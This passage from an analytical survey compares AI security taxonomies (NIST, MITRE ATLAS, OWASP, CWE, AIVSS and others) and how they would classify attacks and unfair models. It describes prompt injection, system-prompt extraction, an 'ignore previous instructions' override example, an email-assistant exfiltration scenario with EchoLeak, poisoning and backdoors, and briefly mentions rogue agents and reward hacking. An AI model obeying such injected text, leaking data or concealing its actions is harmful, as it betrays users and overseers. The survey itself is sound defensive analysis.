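Vassilev and colleagues say they leave out failures such as ordinary inaccuracy because the literature on adversarial machine learning doesn't cover them. Their dimensions would also make accidents hard to add. Goal, capabilities and knowledge all describe an attacker, so the loan model that is unfair by accident would have no value on three of the five dimensions. They mention fairness mainly when discussing trade-offs, as a quality that may suffer when developers optimise a system for something else.

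They also leave out conventional attacks on the computers that run AI systems, which other security taxonomies already cover. If a thief copies a model's parameters from a badly protected server, the company loses the same trade secret as in model extraction, but the theft falls outside this taxonomy.

### What changes for generative AI

The three goals apply to generative AI as well, and Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, misuse enablement, for attacks that bypass the owner's restrictions on a system's use. "Privacy" also covers more for generative AI. A predictive model can expose little beyond its training data and design, but a chatbot may also have access to a customer database or a mailbox while it is running. Its developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, may be a commercial secret. For certain combinations of model and dataset, researchers extracted more than 60% of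 such prompts with a few fixed queries, including a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation.

The list of capabilities shrinks from six to four. Training data control, model control and query access remain, and resource control is new. An attacker has resource control if they can change a web page, document or email that the system reads while running. Resource control matters because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. The SQL injection flaw in the web shop's search box has a similar cause.

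Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prompt injection by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the main user is often the victim.

Training also changes, because one company may build a general-purpose model from huge amounts of internet data that many others then adapt. Poisoning the original training data can therefore affect all of them. Some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content before anyone downloads it. Researchers have also found that a backdoor in a general-purpose model can survive further training by the companies that adapt it.

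### One technique under four goals

The index lists prompt injection (NISTAML.018) under all four goals for generative AI. Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up orders in a database. A customer could use prompt injection to start so much computation that other customers have to wait (availability), to make the chatbot run the customer's own database commands (integrity), to obtain the system prompt (privacy), or to get instructions for making a weapon (misuse enablement). The index lists indirect prompt injection separately, as NISTAML.015, under availability, integrity and privacy.

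Repetition of this kind is common. The index contains 36 entries for attacks but only 23 different numbers.

The main drawback is double counting, because the categories overlap. A report that cites only NISTAML.018 also does not show whether the shop lost a secret or just computing time, so an analyst has to state the attacker's goal as well.

A developer can start from the attacker's goal or the type of attack. Someone worried about leaks can find the relevant techniques under privacy, and someone worried about prompt injection can find most of the defences in one place, because the cause is the same whatever the attacker wants. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev also argues that people can use the index to refer precisely to individual attacks and defences, and that companies can use it to build products that check compliance.

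This seems a good tradeoff as long as people give both the technique and the goal. But the numbering is inconsistent. Prompt injection has the same number under four goals, while model poisoning has a different number under each of availability, integrity and "supply chain attacks", which are a route of attack rather than a goal. A program that compared reports by number alone would match two prompt injections with quite different effects, and could treat two similar cases of model poisoning as unrelated.

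### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, the organisation that runs CWE, also maintains ATLAS, which categorises the steps in an attack. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an online guide, explains the two main levels. A tactic is why an attacker does something at a given stage, and a technique is how. For example, reconnaissance is a tactic, and probing a model's public interface to see how it responds is one technique for carrying it out.

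Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 countermeasures and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. The online guide gives the same totals for the February 2026 version, but Vectra AI mentions additions in that version and MITRE made further updates in April, so the current totals are probably somewhat higher.

A NIST category identifies the result an attacker wants, whereas ATLAS lets an analyst describe the steps the attacker took. Defenders can use those steps to rehearse the attack or to look for a point where they could interrupt it. MITRE (2026) describes work on scripts that let defenders stage prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

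ATLAS also rates the evidence for its techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These ratings are helpful because a technique that works in a laboratory, like the altered road signs, may never have hurt anyone.

The boundary with ATT&CK has become less clear. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among ATT&CK's October additions, so an analyst may now have to check both catalogues.

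### The OWASP Top 10 lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation best known for short ranked lists of security risks. Two of its lists cover generative AI. OWASP (2026) published the current list for language model applications in August 2026, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

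| Number | Language model applications (2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
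| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains how the list for language models differs from the list for agents. The first covers the model as a component inside an application, while the second covers it as an actor that can use tools, keep memories between sessions and cause further events. Many products fit both descriptions, so their developers need both lists.

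Each entry is a risk, which is a looser idea than an attack or a technique. Prompt injection is a method, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is the design decision to give a system more power than it should have. These overlap in the same way as the vulnerability types that Piao and colleagues found in vendors' policies, so one event can easily count as three risks. This is less of a problem for a list meant to help developers decide what to work on than it would be for a taxonomy.

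OWASP ranked the 2026 language model list by combining a vote among practitioners, weighted at 75%, with incident data, weighted at 25%. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident data alone. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect", meaning that developers defend against prompt injection so heavily that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be true, but the low count could also reflect what the databases accept, since many AI flaws never receive a CVE number.

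Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. In Invicti's example, an assistant invents a flaw in a company's code and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. No attacker is involved, so NIST's taxonomy would exclude this case, but OWASP counts it as a security risk. Rogue agents, the last entry on the agent list, don't need an attacker either. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe them as agents that conceal things and act on their own initiative. OWASP has therefore moved some way towards the broader idea of a failure mode. However, neither list has an entry for bias or discrimination, so the accidentally unfair loan model would have no obvious place in them even if it ran on a language model.

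### AI entries in CWE

CWE's unit is the weakness. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) gives a total of 956 weaknesses for version 5.0, released in October. Few of them concern AI in particular. In the previous version, from April, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* grouped 17 weaknesses that are relevant to AI, and only four of these were specific to it:

- CWE-1039 covers systems that fail to detect or handle inputs altered to cause a wrong classification, such as the stop sign.
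- CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427 covers prompts built in such a way that a language model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434 covers settings that make a generative model produce too many erroneous or unexpected outputs.

The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that also occur in AI products, such as missing checks on who may read a file. MITRE argues that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses of this kind. It treats "excessive agency", which OWASP ranks third among the risks of language models, as another name for CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". On this view, an email assistant with more access than it needs has the same flaw as any other program with unnecessary privileges.

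CWE-1434 is unusual because its description doesn't mention an attacker or a modified input. A chatbot that keeps inventing court cases could therefore qualify, but only if a badly chosen setting is the cause.

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* acknowledges that the approach is difficult to apply to AI, because common attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them. For example, MITRE's *CWE-1427* treats prompt injection as the name of an attack, which may succeed because of the weakness that entry describes or because of another.

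The entry illustrates the weakness with a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by an order to ignore previous instructions and write a poem in the style of a pirate, and the chatbot does so. The programmer can fix this by rejecting any input that isn't a plain CWE number. This fix doesn't work for an email assistant, which has to accept whatever people write.

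Analysts have assigned few vulnerabilities to the entry so far. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19, the newest from August 2026. An older one, which GCVE also records, let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue (a discussion page) on the software platform GitLab.

### One malicious email in four lists

Suppose a woman has an email assistant that can read her inbox and send messages for her. A stranger sends her an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward any letters from her clinic to an outside address. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant processes the stranger's email along with the rest and sends her test results to the stranger.

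Something very similar has happened to a real product. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single crafted email extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the user clicking anything.

In NIST's taxonomy, the system is generative, the stage is deployment and the goal is a privacy compromise. The attack requires resource control, which the stranger has because the assistant will read an email the stranger wrote. The stranger probably knows little about the model. Vassilev and colleagues use almost the same example, an email client that forwards messages to an attacker, under the heading "compromising connected resources". The case is also partly an integrity violation, since the assistant did the stranger's task as well as the user's.

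An analyst using ATLAS would break the attack into steps. The hidden text is an indirect prompt injection, and the forwarding is exfiltration, the tactic of getting data out. The analyst could also include earlier steps, such as finding out which assistant the woman uses.

In the OWASP lists, the category depends on whether the assistant is a component or an actor. Because it sends email by itself, agent goal hijack is the natural choice, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak in that category. But the case also fits the first three risks on the language model list.

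CWE is the hardest of the four to apply, because an analyst has to decide what the developer did wrong. CWE-1427 seems to fit, but MITRE warns that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, such as trusting a source the developer should not have trusted. CWE-250 may also apply because the assistant could send mail without asking, as may CWE-1426 because nobody checked the assistant's output before it acted.

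| List | Unit | Place of the email attack | Missing information about the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Attack | Privacy compromise, by indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | What the letters contained and what their loss did to her |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic or technique | A sequence that includes indirect prompt injection and exfiltration | Whose data it was, since the steps are the same for test results and sales figures |
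| OWASP Top 10 lists | Ranked risk | Agent goal hijack; also prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | How badly she suffered, since the rank applies to a risk across many applications |
| CWE | Software weakness | CWE-1427, CWE-250 or CWE-1426, depending on the mistake | Everything except the technical effect, which is "Read Application Data" |

An organisation that uses several of these lists needs a way to translate between them. The 2026 OWASP language model list has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE and the agent list. According to Invicti, the nine include two NIST documents but not the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. A company that received a report citing NISTAML.015 would have to find the matching OWASP risk itself.

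None of the lists has a category for the kind of person harmed or the seriousness of the harm. Vassilev and colleagues come closest when they point out that indirect prompt injection often harms the system's main user. But other people may be harmed too. If one of the clinic's letters discusses a hereditary disease, the stranger has also learned something about the woman's daughter, who may never have used the assistant and had no say in what it could read. This makes little difference to the developer, since the same repair would protect them both. But a count of attacks or weaknesses would be of little use to a regulator who wants to know how many people have had medical secrets exposed through AI systems.

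## How is a single vulnerability classified from start to finish?

Unlike the four lists in the previous section, the scheme proposed in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (Pispa and Halunen, 2024) records whether a flaw makes a system unfair. An analyst who uses it decides where in a system's life cycle a vulnerability lies, which desirable qualities it damages, and how far it lets an attacker push the system away from its intended behaviour. Those qualities include fairness and privacy as well as accuracy and safety, so the analyst makes an ethical judgement as part of a security classification.

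Pispa and Halunen, two Finnish cybersecurity researchers, designed the scheme after reviewing earlier frameworks and finding all of them deficient. For instance, they thought ATLAS was too detailed. One vulnerability can also enable several ATLAS attack techniques, so an analyst might have to enter the same flaw several times.

### The three steps

The first step is to place the vulnerability in one of three phases. Development covers the design of the system and the tools its developers use, so a tampered software library belongs here. Training covers the process by which the model learns. This phase includes poisoned data and training sets that are unrepresentative by accident, so the scheme covers the accidentally unfair loan model. Deployment covers the system's launch, use and maintenance, and includes adversarial examples and attacks that recover training data. The phase is meant to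 help other organisations work out which part of their own systems to check.

In step two, the analyst names every trustworthiness attribute that the vulnerability damages. A trustworthiness attribute is a quality that people expect of an AI system. Pispa and Halunen use seven, which they adapted from a framework by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency:

- Accuracy: the model's predictions match reality.
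- Fairness: decisions are equitable and rest on evidence, not on bias, whether or not anyone introduced the bias deliberately.
- Privacy: personal data stays private, and so do unpublished details of the system, such as the model's parameters.
- Reliability: similar inputs give similar results, within statistical error.
- Resiliency: the system works properly under attack and recovers afterwards.
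- Robustness: the system keeps at least its minimum acceptable performance under attack.
- Safety: the system does not harm people, society or the environment.

Step three rates the effect of exploiting the vulnerability on a seven-level scale. An action is "directed" if the attacker can choose it, and "within bounds" if the system could normally do it. The table gives two numbers for each level because Pispa and Halunen use both.

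| Counting from one | Counting from zero | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The AI performs correctly, or other controls correct any deviation | A flaw worth monitoring in case it becomes exploitable |
| 2 | 1 | The AI works as intended, but at reduced capacity | Less accurate predictions or slower responses |
| 3 | 2 | The AI does nothing or becomes unavailable | An attack that overloads the system |
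| 4 | 3 | Unintended, undirected actions within bounds | A loan system misjudges applications, but the attacker can't choose which |
| 5 | 4 | Unintended, directed actions within bounds | The attacker gets chosen loan applications approved or rejected |
| 6 | 5 | Unintended, undirected actions out of bounds | A robot flails beyond the normal limits of its joints |
| 7 | 6 | Unintended, directed actions out of bounds | The attacker installs software on the machines that run the AI |

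The scale measures departure from what the system's creator intended. Pispa and Halunen chose this measure because AI systems are supposed to act autonomously, so an owner's lack of direct control is not a malfunction. It works less well for fairness. If an attacker poisons a bank's training data so that the loan model rejects one group of applicants, the effect is directed and within bounds. If the same rejections result from skewed historical data, they are undirected at most. If the bank built the model to reject that group, the model performs as its creator intended and gets the lowest rating. An analyst could still name fairness in step two, but the rating in step three would suggest that nothing had gone wrong.

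Classifying privacy vulnerabilities raises a similar problem. Someone could use membership inference to learn a neighbour's diagnosis from a hospital's model while the model still performs correctly, and the level for models that perform correctly is meant for mostly informational vulnerabilities.

### Tampered hardware

Pispa and Halunen demonstrate the taxonomy on two published attacks. They chose research papers over flaws in real products because public databases lack some of the information their three steps require.

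One of the attacks, described in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), hides a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in a chip that runs image-recognition models. When triggered, the Trojan reroutes data between the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic, so the calculations come out wrong. It adds only 0.27% to the circuitry, so a buyer would be unlikely to notice it.

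Pispa and Halunen place this vulnerability in development, since the tampered chip would enter through the supply chain. They say it damages accuracy, fairness, reliability and robustness, because the chip no longer carries out the calculations its designers specified. They rate the effect "level 1 or 2", depending on how much the Trojan changes the results and how the model is used.

Accuracy clearly belongs on the list. One model, LeNet, normally classified 98.21% of images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 86.20% when a pattern in the image data triggered the Trojan, and to 8.93% when the chip's configuration settings did. The case for fairness is much weaker, because Hou and colleagues measured overall accuracy and not whether the errors affected some people more than others. Part of the definition of fairness is that decisions depend only on evidence, and any tampering arguably violates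 that. But if that were enough, almost every integrity attack would count as unfair, and the attribute would no longer single out discrimination.

The meaning of "level 1 or 2" also depends on whether the levels are numbered from one or from zero. It means that the system works correctly or at reduced capacity if numbering starts at one, and that it works at reduced capacity or is unavailable if numbering starts at zero. The measurements fit numbering from zero better. An accuracy of 86.20% is reduced capacity, while 8.93% is no better than guessing among ten categories. The lower figure fits unavailability because Pispa and Halunen treat a system as unavailable if its analysis is too poor to support any meaningful decision.

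Hou and colleagues also mention earlier hardware Trojans that gave an attacker precise control over a model's classifications. Those would count as directed, so a catalogue would have to rate each hardware Trojan separately instead of giving them all the same level.

### Altered stop signs

The other example is the road-sign experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained two classifiers to recognise road signs, then searched for stickers that would make the classifiers mislabel a sign. If *f* is the classifier, *x* an image of a stop sign and *δ* the change the stickers make, the attacker wants *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*\*, where *y*\* is a wrong label the attacker has chosen. The search favours small changes and printable colours, and it uses many images of the sign so that the stickers work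 at different distances and angles.

When researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the first classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled while driving towards it. The second classifier, for which the target label was "Speed Limit 80", was wrong in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of sampled frames.

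Pispa and Halunen classify an attack that makes a car misread a stop sign as a deployment vulnerability that damages accuracy and safety. They rate it "level 3" and describe the effect as undirected actions within normal bounds, because the car wouldn't necessarily speed up. They would raise the rating to "level 4" if the attacker made a speed limit sign look like a stop sign, because the car would most likely brake.

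These numbers only make sense if the scale starts at zero. In the printed list, which runs from one to seven, level 3 means that the system does nothing or is unavailable, and level 4 means that it takes undirected actions within bounds. Two analysts could agree about the stop sign and still record different numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, Pispa and Halunen give another attack a 7, which doesn't exist if the scale starts at zero. Until someone settles the numbering, an analyst should record the level's description as well as its number.

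### The classifier and the car

Deciding which system to rate is harder. Eykholt and colleagues chose in advance which wrong label the classifier should output, so the attack is directed if the system being rated is the classifier. Pispa and Halunen call it undirected because they are rating a car. But no car in the experiment acted on the classifier's output. Eykholt and colleagues filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car and, in the main tests, cropped the images by hand.

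In tests on real cars, however, most attacks failed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands. The stickers were meant to hide a sign from the car, not to change its meaning. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the machine learning model used to design the stickers, 28 had no effect. The paper's reproduction of Eykholt and colleagues' attack did work on one car's stop-sign display, in all three runs.

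Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory, even if it has been out of view for a minute, and only clear it when they pass its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one success.

The same weakness in a classifier could therefore get the lowest rating in a car that corrects for it and a much higher one in a car that doesn't. Pispa and Halunen give the Trojan a range because they recognise that the effect depends on the implementation. A fixed rule about what counts as the system would help. *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions* presents an older software taxonomy that defines its level of abstraction. An AI taxonomy could likewise require the analyst to name the product, and to leave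 the rating blank if nobody has tested one.

### Does "deployment" describe the flaw?

Pispa and Halunen place the stop-sign vulnerability in deployment because the attacker would put stickers on signs that cars encounter on the road. The attack happens then, but the classifier became sensitive to such patterns during training and would have the same weakness even if no car ever used it. The paper is also inconsistent about what step one identifies, introducing it as the vulnerability's location but later labeling the result "attack vector".

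This matters because the phase is supposed to show other developers where to look. A carmaker that sees "deployment" might check how its cars process camera images. That could be worthwhile, given what Wang and colleagues found about memory, but the carmaker may not think of retraining the model. CWE-1427, which GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, avoids the problem by describing the developer's mistake in building prompts, which is the same no matter when someone exploits it.

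It would probably be enough to record the phase in which a flaw enters and the phase in which someone exploits it. The stop-sign flaw would then be "training, deployment" and the hardware Trojan "development, deployment". Backdoors would also fit, since an attacker must act in both phases.

### The missing attributes

Pispa and Halunen left out four attributes from the ENISA framework: security, explainability, transparency and accountability. Leaving out security makes sense because every security vulnerability damages security by definition, so naming it would add no information.

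Their reason for dropping explainability is less convincing. They argue that a system with a vulnerability doesn't function as intended and so can't be explained. But engineers can often explain a malfunction well. Hou and colleagues, for example, list the wrong connections their Trojan makes and how each one changes the calculation. The argument also conflicts with the lowest level of the scale, which is for vulnerable systems that still perform correctly.

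Taken at face value, the same argument would rule out reliability, since people can hardly rely on a system that doesn't work as intended. Pispa and Halunen keep reliability because they define it narrowly, as giving similar results for similar inputs. A loan model with a backdoor that approves every applicant with a certain job title is still reliable in this sense. They could have kept explainability too if they had defined it as narrowly, for example as whether the bank can give rejected applicants the true reasons.

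They drop transparency on similar grounds, and accountability because any technical vulnerability leaves the system's maker less able to ensure that the system works properly. These are large omissions for AI ethics, since ethics guidelines mention transparency more often than any other principle. Suppose an attacker alters only the explanations that a bank's system sends to rejected applicants, so that a biased model appears to have judged them on income. The decisions are no less fair than before, but the applicants have lost their best evidence for an appeal. None of the seven attributes fits this attack very well.

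### Would two people classify alike?

Pispa and Halunen rated both examples themselves and report no test in which different people classified the same vulnerabilities, so we don't know how often people would agree. Disagreement seems likely in step two, where resiliency and robustness both concern how well a system works under attack, and in step three, where the rating depends on which product the analyst has in mind.

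Experience with CVSS, the severity score for ordinary software, suggests that written definitions don't remove such disagreement. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes manual scoring as often influenced by subjective interpretation. In the study, five families of language models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, scored more than 31,000 CVE entries. The models did much better than a simple baseline on some parts of the score, such as the effect on availability, but only modestly better on others, such as how complex the attack is. The models tended to get the same entries wrong, and combining their answers helped very little, possibly because those entries lack the necessary information. If so, better raters wouldn't solve the problem.

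Pispa and Halunen's taxonomy would be fairly easy to test. Several analysts could independently classify a few dozen vulnerabilities, and a researcher could calculate Cohen's kappa for each step. Weighted kappa would be better for the seven levels, since confusing neighbouring levels is a smaller mistake than confusing the lowest with the highest.

### Later uses

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) adopt the taxonomy in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review of threat intelligence, the information about attackers and their methods that organisations collect and share to prepare for attacks. They want a knowledge base for AI that covers potential weaknesses as well as past incidents, and they think the taxonomy could be its foundation. They repeat the traffic-sign example with the same phase and attributes but give it no level, which avoids the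 numbering problem. Their endorsement is not much evidence that the scheme works, because they don't classify any new vulnerabilities with it or check whether analysts agree on classifications.

Pispa and Halunen suggested two further steps: classifying existing vulnerabilities systematically and building a severity score on top of the taxonomy. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a similar project with its own categories. Its researchers manually sorted more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. These groups fall into seven domains, including "Model Behavior" and "Privacy and Compliance", and feed into a risk score. Each incident goes into only one group, whereas Pispa and Halunen allow for a vulnerability to damage several attributes at once.

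### From effect to severity

Pispa and Halunen warn that their seven levels measure how much control an attacker gains, not how severe the attack is. Severity also depends on what the system does and who relies on it. In their comparison, an attack that disables a self-driving car's collision avoidance is level 3, counting from one, while an attack that gives some control over the system behind the car's infotainment screen is level 7. The first attack is far more likely to kill someone.

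They see this dependence on context as the main difficulty in scoring AI flaws. For ordinary software, a CVE entry names the affected product, which gives the scorer some context. But a weakness in a type of model may appear both in a toy and in a hospital.

Some researchers apply existing scoring methods to AI. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) rates attacks on language-model systems with CVSS version 3.1 because organisations already use it, but recommends version 4.0 for future work, partly because it can account for safety requirements. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares CVSS 3.1 with the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method that also factors in the skill an attacker needs. The two methods mostly gave the same label, but one attack was "medium" under CVSS and "low" under OWASP. The OWASP label depends on separate bands for likelihood and impact, not on the total score, so an attack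 that scored 32.1 was "high" while others that scored 33.1 were "medium".

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers whether jailbreaks need their own severity score.

The most detailed attempt so far is for agents. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), whose version 0.8 Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* in March. Its premise is that the same software flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on it. The calculation starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, *B*. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds them up to get *F*. The final score is

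*S* = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. *M* is 1 for weak protective measures, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the flaw in the email assistant from the previous section has a CVSS score of 6.0, which is "medium". The assistant's features add up to 5, and someone has demonstrated the attack. The features therefore add 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94, for a total of 7.9, which is "high". Strong protection multiplies the total by 0.67, which reduces it to 5.3. This is below the original 6.0, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. No flaw with strong protection can score above 6.7, so none can be "high" or "critical". OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections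 work.

OWASP also warns that the scores only rank flaws. It says that a 9.4 and a 9.7 should get the same priority, and that scores should not be averaged across flaws. This is sensible, but the formula itself adds up ten rough ratings, counting half a point for autonomy the same as half a point for memory. OWASP is working on decision trees to help organisations turn a score into a decision that suits their circumstances.

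None of the ten features concerns fairness or the people affected. *AIVSS scoring system for OWASP*, by the vendor Precize, lists "Ethical Implications" among the measures in the earlier version 0.5, but version 0.8 has no such factor. If two flaws in the same agent have equal CVSS scores and equally mature exploits and protections, they get the same AIVSS score, even if one exposes sales figures and the other lets an attacker turn down loan applicants from one ethnic group.

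## Can security failures and ethical failures share one catalogue?

A company that wants to know what can go wrong with its model would probably prefer a single catalogue to separate ones for attacks and unfair decisions. Some researchers have built combined catalogues by sorting failures according to whether anyone intended them, others by listing security and ethics as separate domains, and others by grouping all failures by the harm that results.

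A hiring model that rejects women is a good test of these arrangements because there is a well-documented real case. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, and that its experimental tool rated candidates from one to five stars. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 37*, the training data was a decade of résumés, largely from men. Although nobody had attacked the system, the model learned to penalise terms like "women's" and graduates of certain all-women's colleges. Fortune (2018) adds that it favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers apparently use more often. The team tried to correct this but decided that it couldn't stop the model from discriminating in other ways, and Amazon reportedly ended the project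 at the start of 2017.

### Sorting by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional and 6 unintentional failures. The Microsoft and Harvard group had noticed that developers and lawyers tended to interpret machine learning failures as familiar software attacks such as data theft. They wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share a more accurate vocabulary. An intentional failure requires an active adversary trying to subvert the system. An unintentional failure occurs when the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

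For each attack, the group also considers whether the attacker breaks a traditional rule about access:

| Intentional failure | Example or method | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Adding noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan looks abnormal to the model | No |
| Poisoning | Adding malicious samples, at a rate of 8%, which changed a drug dose by 75% for half of patients | No |
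| Model inversion | Reconstructing a person's face from a name and access to the model | No |
| Membership inference | Working out whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Copying a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes | No |
| Reprogramming | Making an image classifier count squares | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Wearing specially made glasses to defeat facial recognition | No |
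| Malicious provider | Recovering a customer's training data from the customer's model | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampering with a model that other developers download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Training a hidden trigger into a customer's model | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Using a bug in a software library that the system relies on | Yes |

An access rule determines who may enter a system and what they may do there. A thief who uses a stolen password breaks such a rule. Someone who adds noise to an X-ray image does not, because they prepare the image offline and submit it as any legitimate user would, without special privileges. A query designed to extract a secret also goes through the same channel as an ordinary one. Poisoning can work this way too if a model learns from its users. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, learned from its conversations, so anyone who wanted to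 corrupt it needed only a Twitter account.

This makes the column useful to a security team. Passwords and permissions are a large part of ordinary security, but they do little against people who already have permission. A law against unauthorised access may not apply to them either.

The one-word answers are less reliable than they look. Poisoning gets a "no", but someone who inserts false records into a hospital's private database would probably have to break in first. Siva Kumar and colleagues qualify three of the "yes" answers. For instance, a provider's contract with a customer may permit the access that the provider misuses. For supply chain attacks, they leave open whether tampering with a shared model is punishable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For software dependencies, their stated reason is that a trusted party misuses its access, but in their example an adversary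 sends a corrupt input to trigger a bug, and nothing suggests that this adversary is trusted.

### Where discrimination would go

The six unintended failures are:

- Reward hacking: a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) pursues the reward its designer stated instead of the one the designer wanted.
- Side effects: a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its reward only covers moving a box.
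- Distributional shift: a system trained to avoid lava in a simulation fails when researchers move the lava slightly.
- Natural adversarial examples: the model gets an input wrong although nobody altered it.
- Common corruption: fog, noise or a tilted camera confuses the model.
- Incomplete testing: nobody tested the system in the conditions it would face.

Siva Kumar and colleagues label all six unintentional failures as threats to the "safety of the system", and discrimination isn't among them. The hiring model could still fit their general definition of an unintentional failure. One could call its output formally correct because it reproduced a pattern in the training data, but an analyst would have to interpret "unsafe" as including "unfair".

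None of the six is a good match. Reward hacking is the closest, because the model's objective differed from what Amazon presumably wanted. The AI Incident Database applies a similar label, "specification", which covers behaviour that doesn't match the designer's true intentions. But the 2019 list limits reward hacking to reinforcement learning, and there is no sign in the news reports that Amazon used it. Distributional shift is also arguable, since the model learned mostly from men's résumés and then judged women's. Incomplete testing is a weaker choice because Amazon's own team found the bias.

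If a saboteur had poisoned the training data to produce the same rejections, the case would belong under poisoning. An employer who deliberately built a model to reject women would be harder to place. The discrimination would be intentional, but no adversary would be subverting the system, so neither half of the list covers it. The list's division by intent is really a division by whether there is an attacker, and many of the worst intentions in AI ethics are those of the system's owner.

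The split can also separate failures with the same technical cause. Misreading a stop sign because of stickers counts as an intentional failure and misreading it in fog as an unintended one, even if better training would fix both. Still, the split is practical for a company that has one team that handles attacks and another that handles quality. Microsoft used the taxonomy to change its development process, so that engineers assess threats to machine learning systems before release and security staff have a standard way to classify reported vulnerabilities. Microsoft later produced a separate taxonomy for agents.

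### Security and ethics side by side

In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar announced AVID's taxonomy, which has separate domains for security, ethics and performance. Auditors can use its "effect" view to see what can go wrong with a model, dataset or system, and developers can use its "lifecycle" view to see what can go wrong at each step of their work.

Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the full set of categories. Ethics has four:

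- Bias and discrimination, divided into group fairness and individual fairness.
- Explainability, divided into global explanations (how the model reaches decisions in general) and local ones (why it reached a particular decision).
- User actions, divided into toxicity and polarisation or exclusion.
- Misinformation, divided into "deliberative" and "generative".

Some of the placements are surprising. Privacy and safety are under performance, with accuracy and scaling, rather than under ethics, although Krawczyk and colleagues themselves summarise the ethics domain as "bias and privacy issues". "Insufficient training data" is under security, in a category called "model bypass" that also contains adversarial examples.

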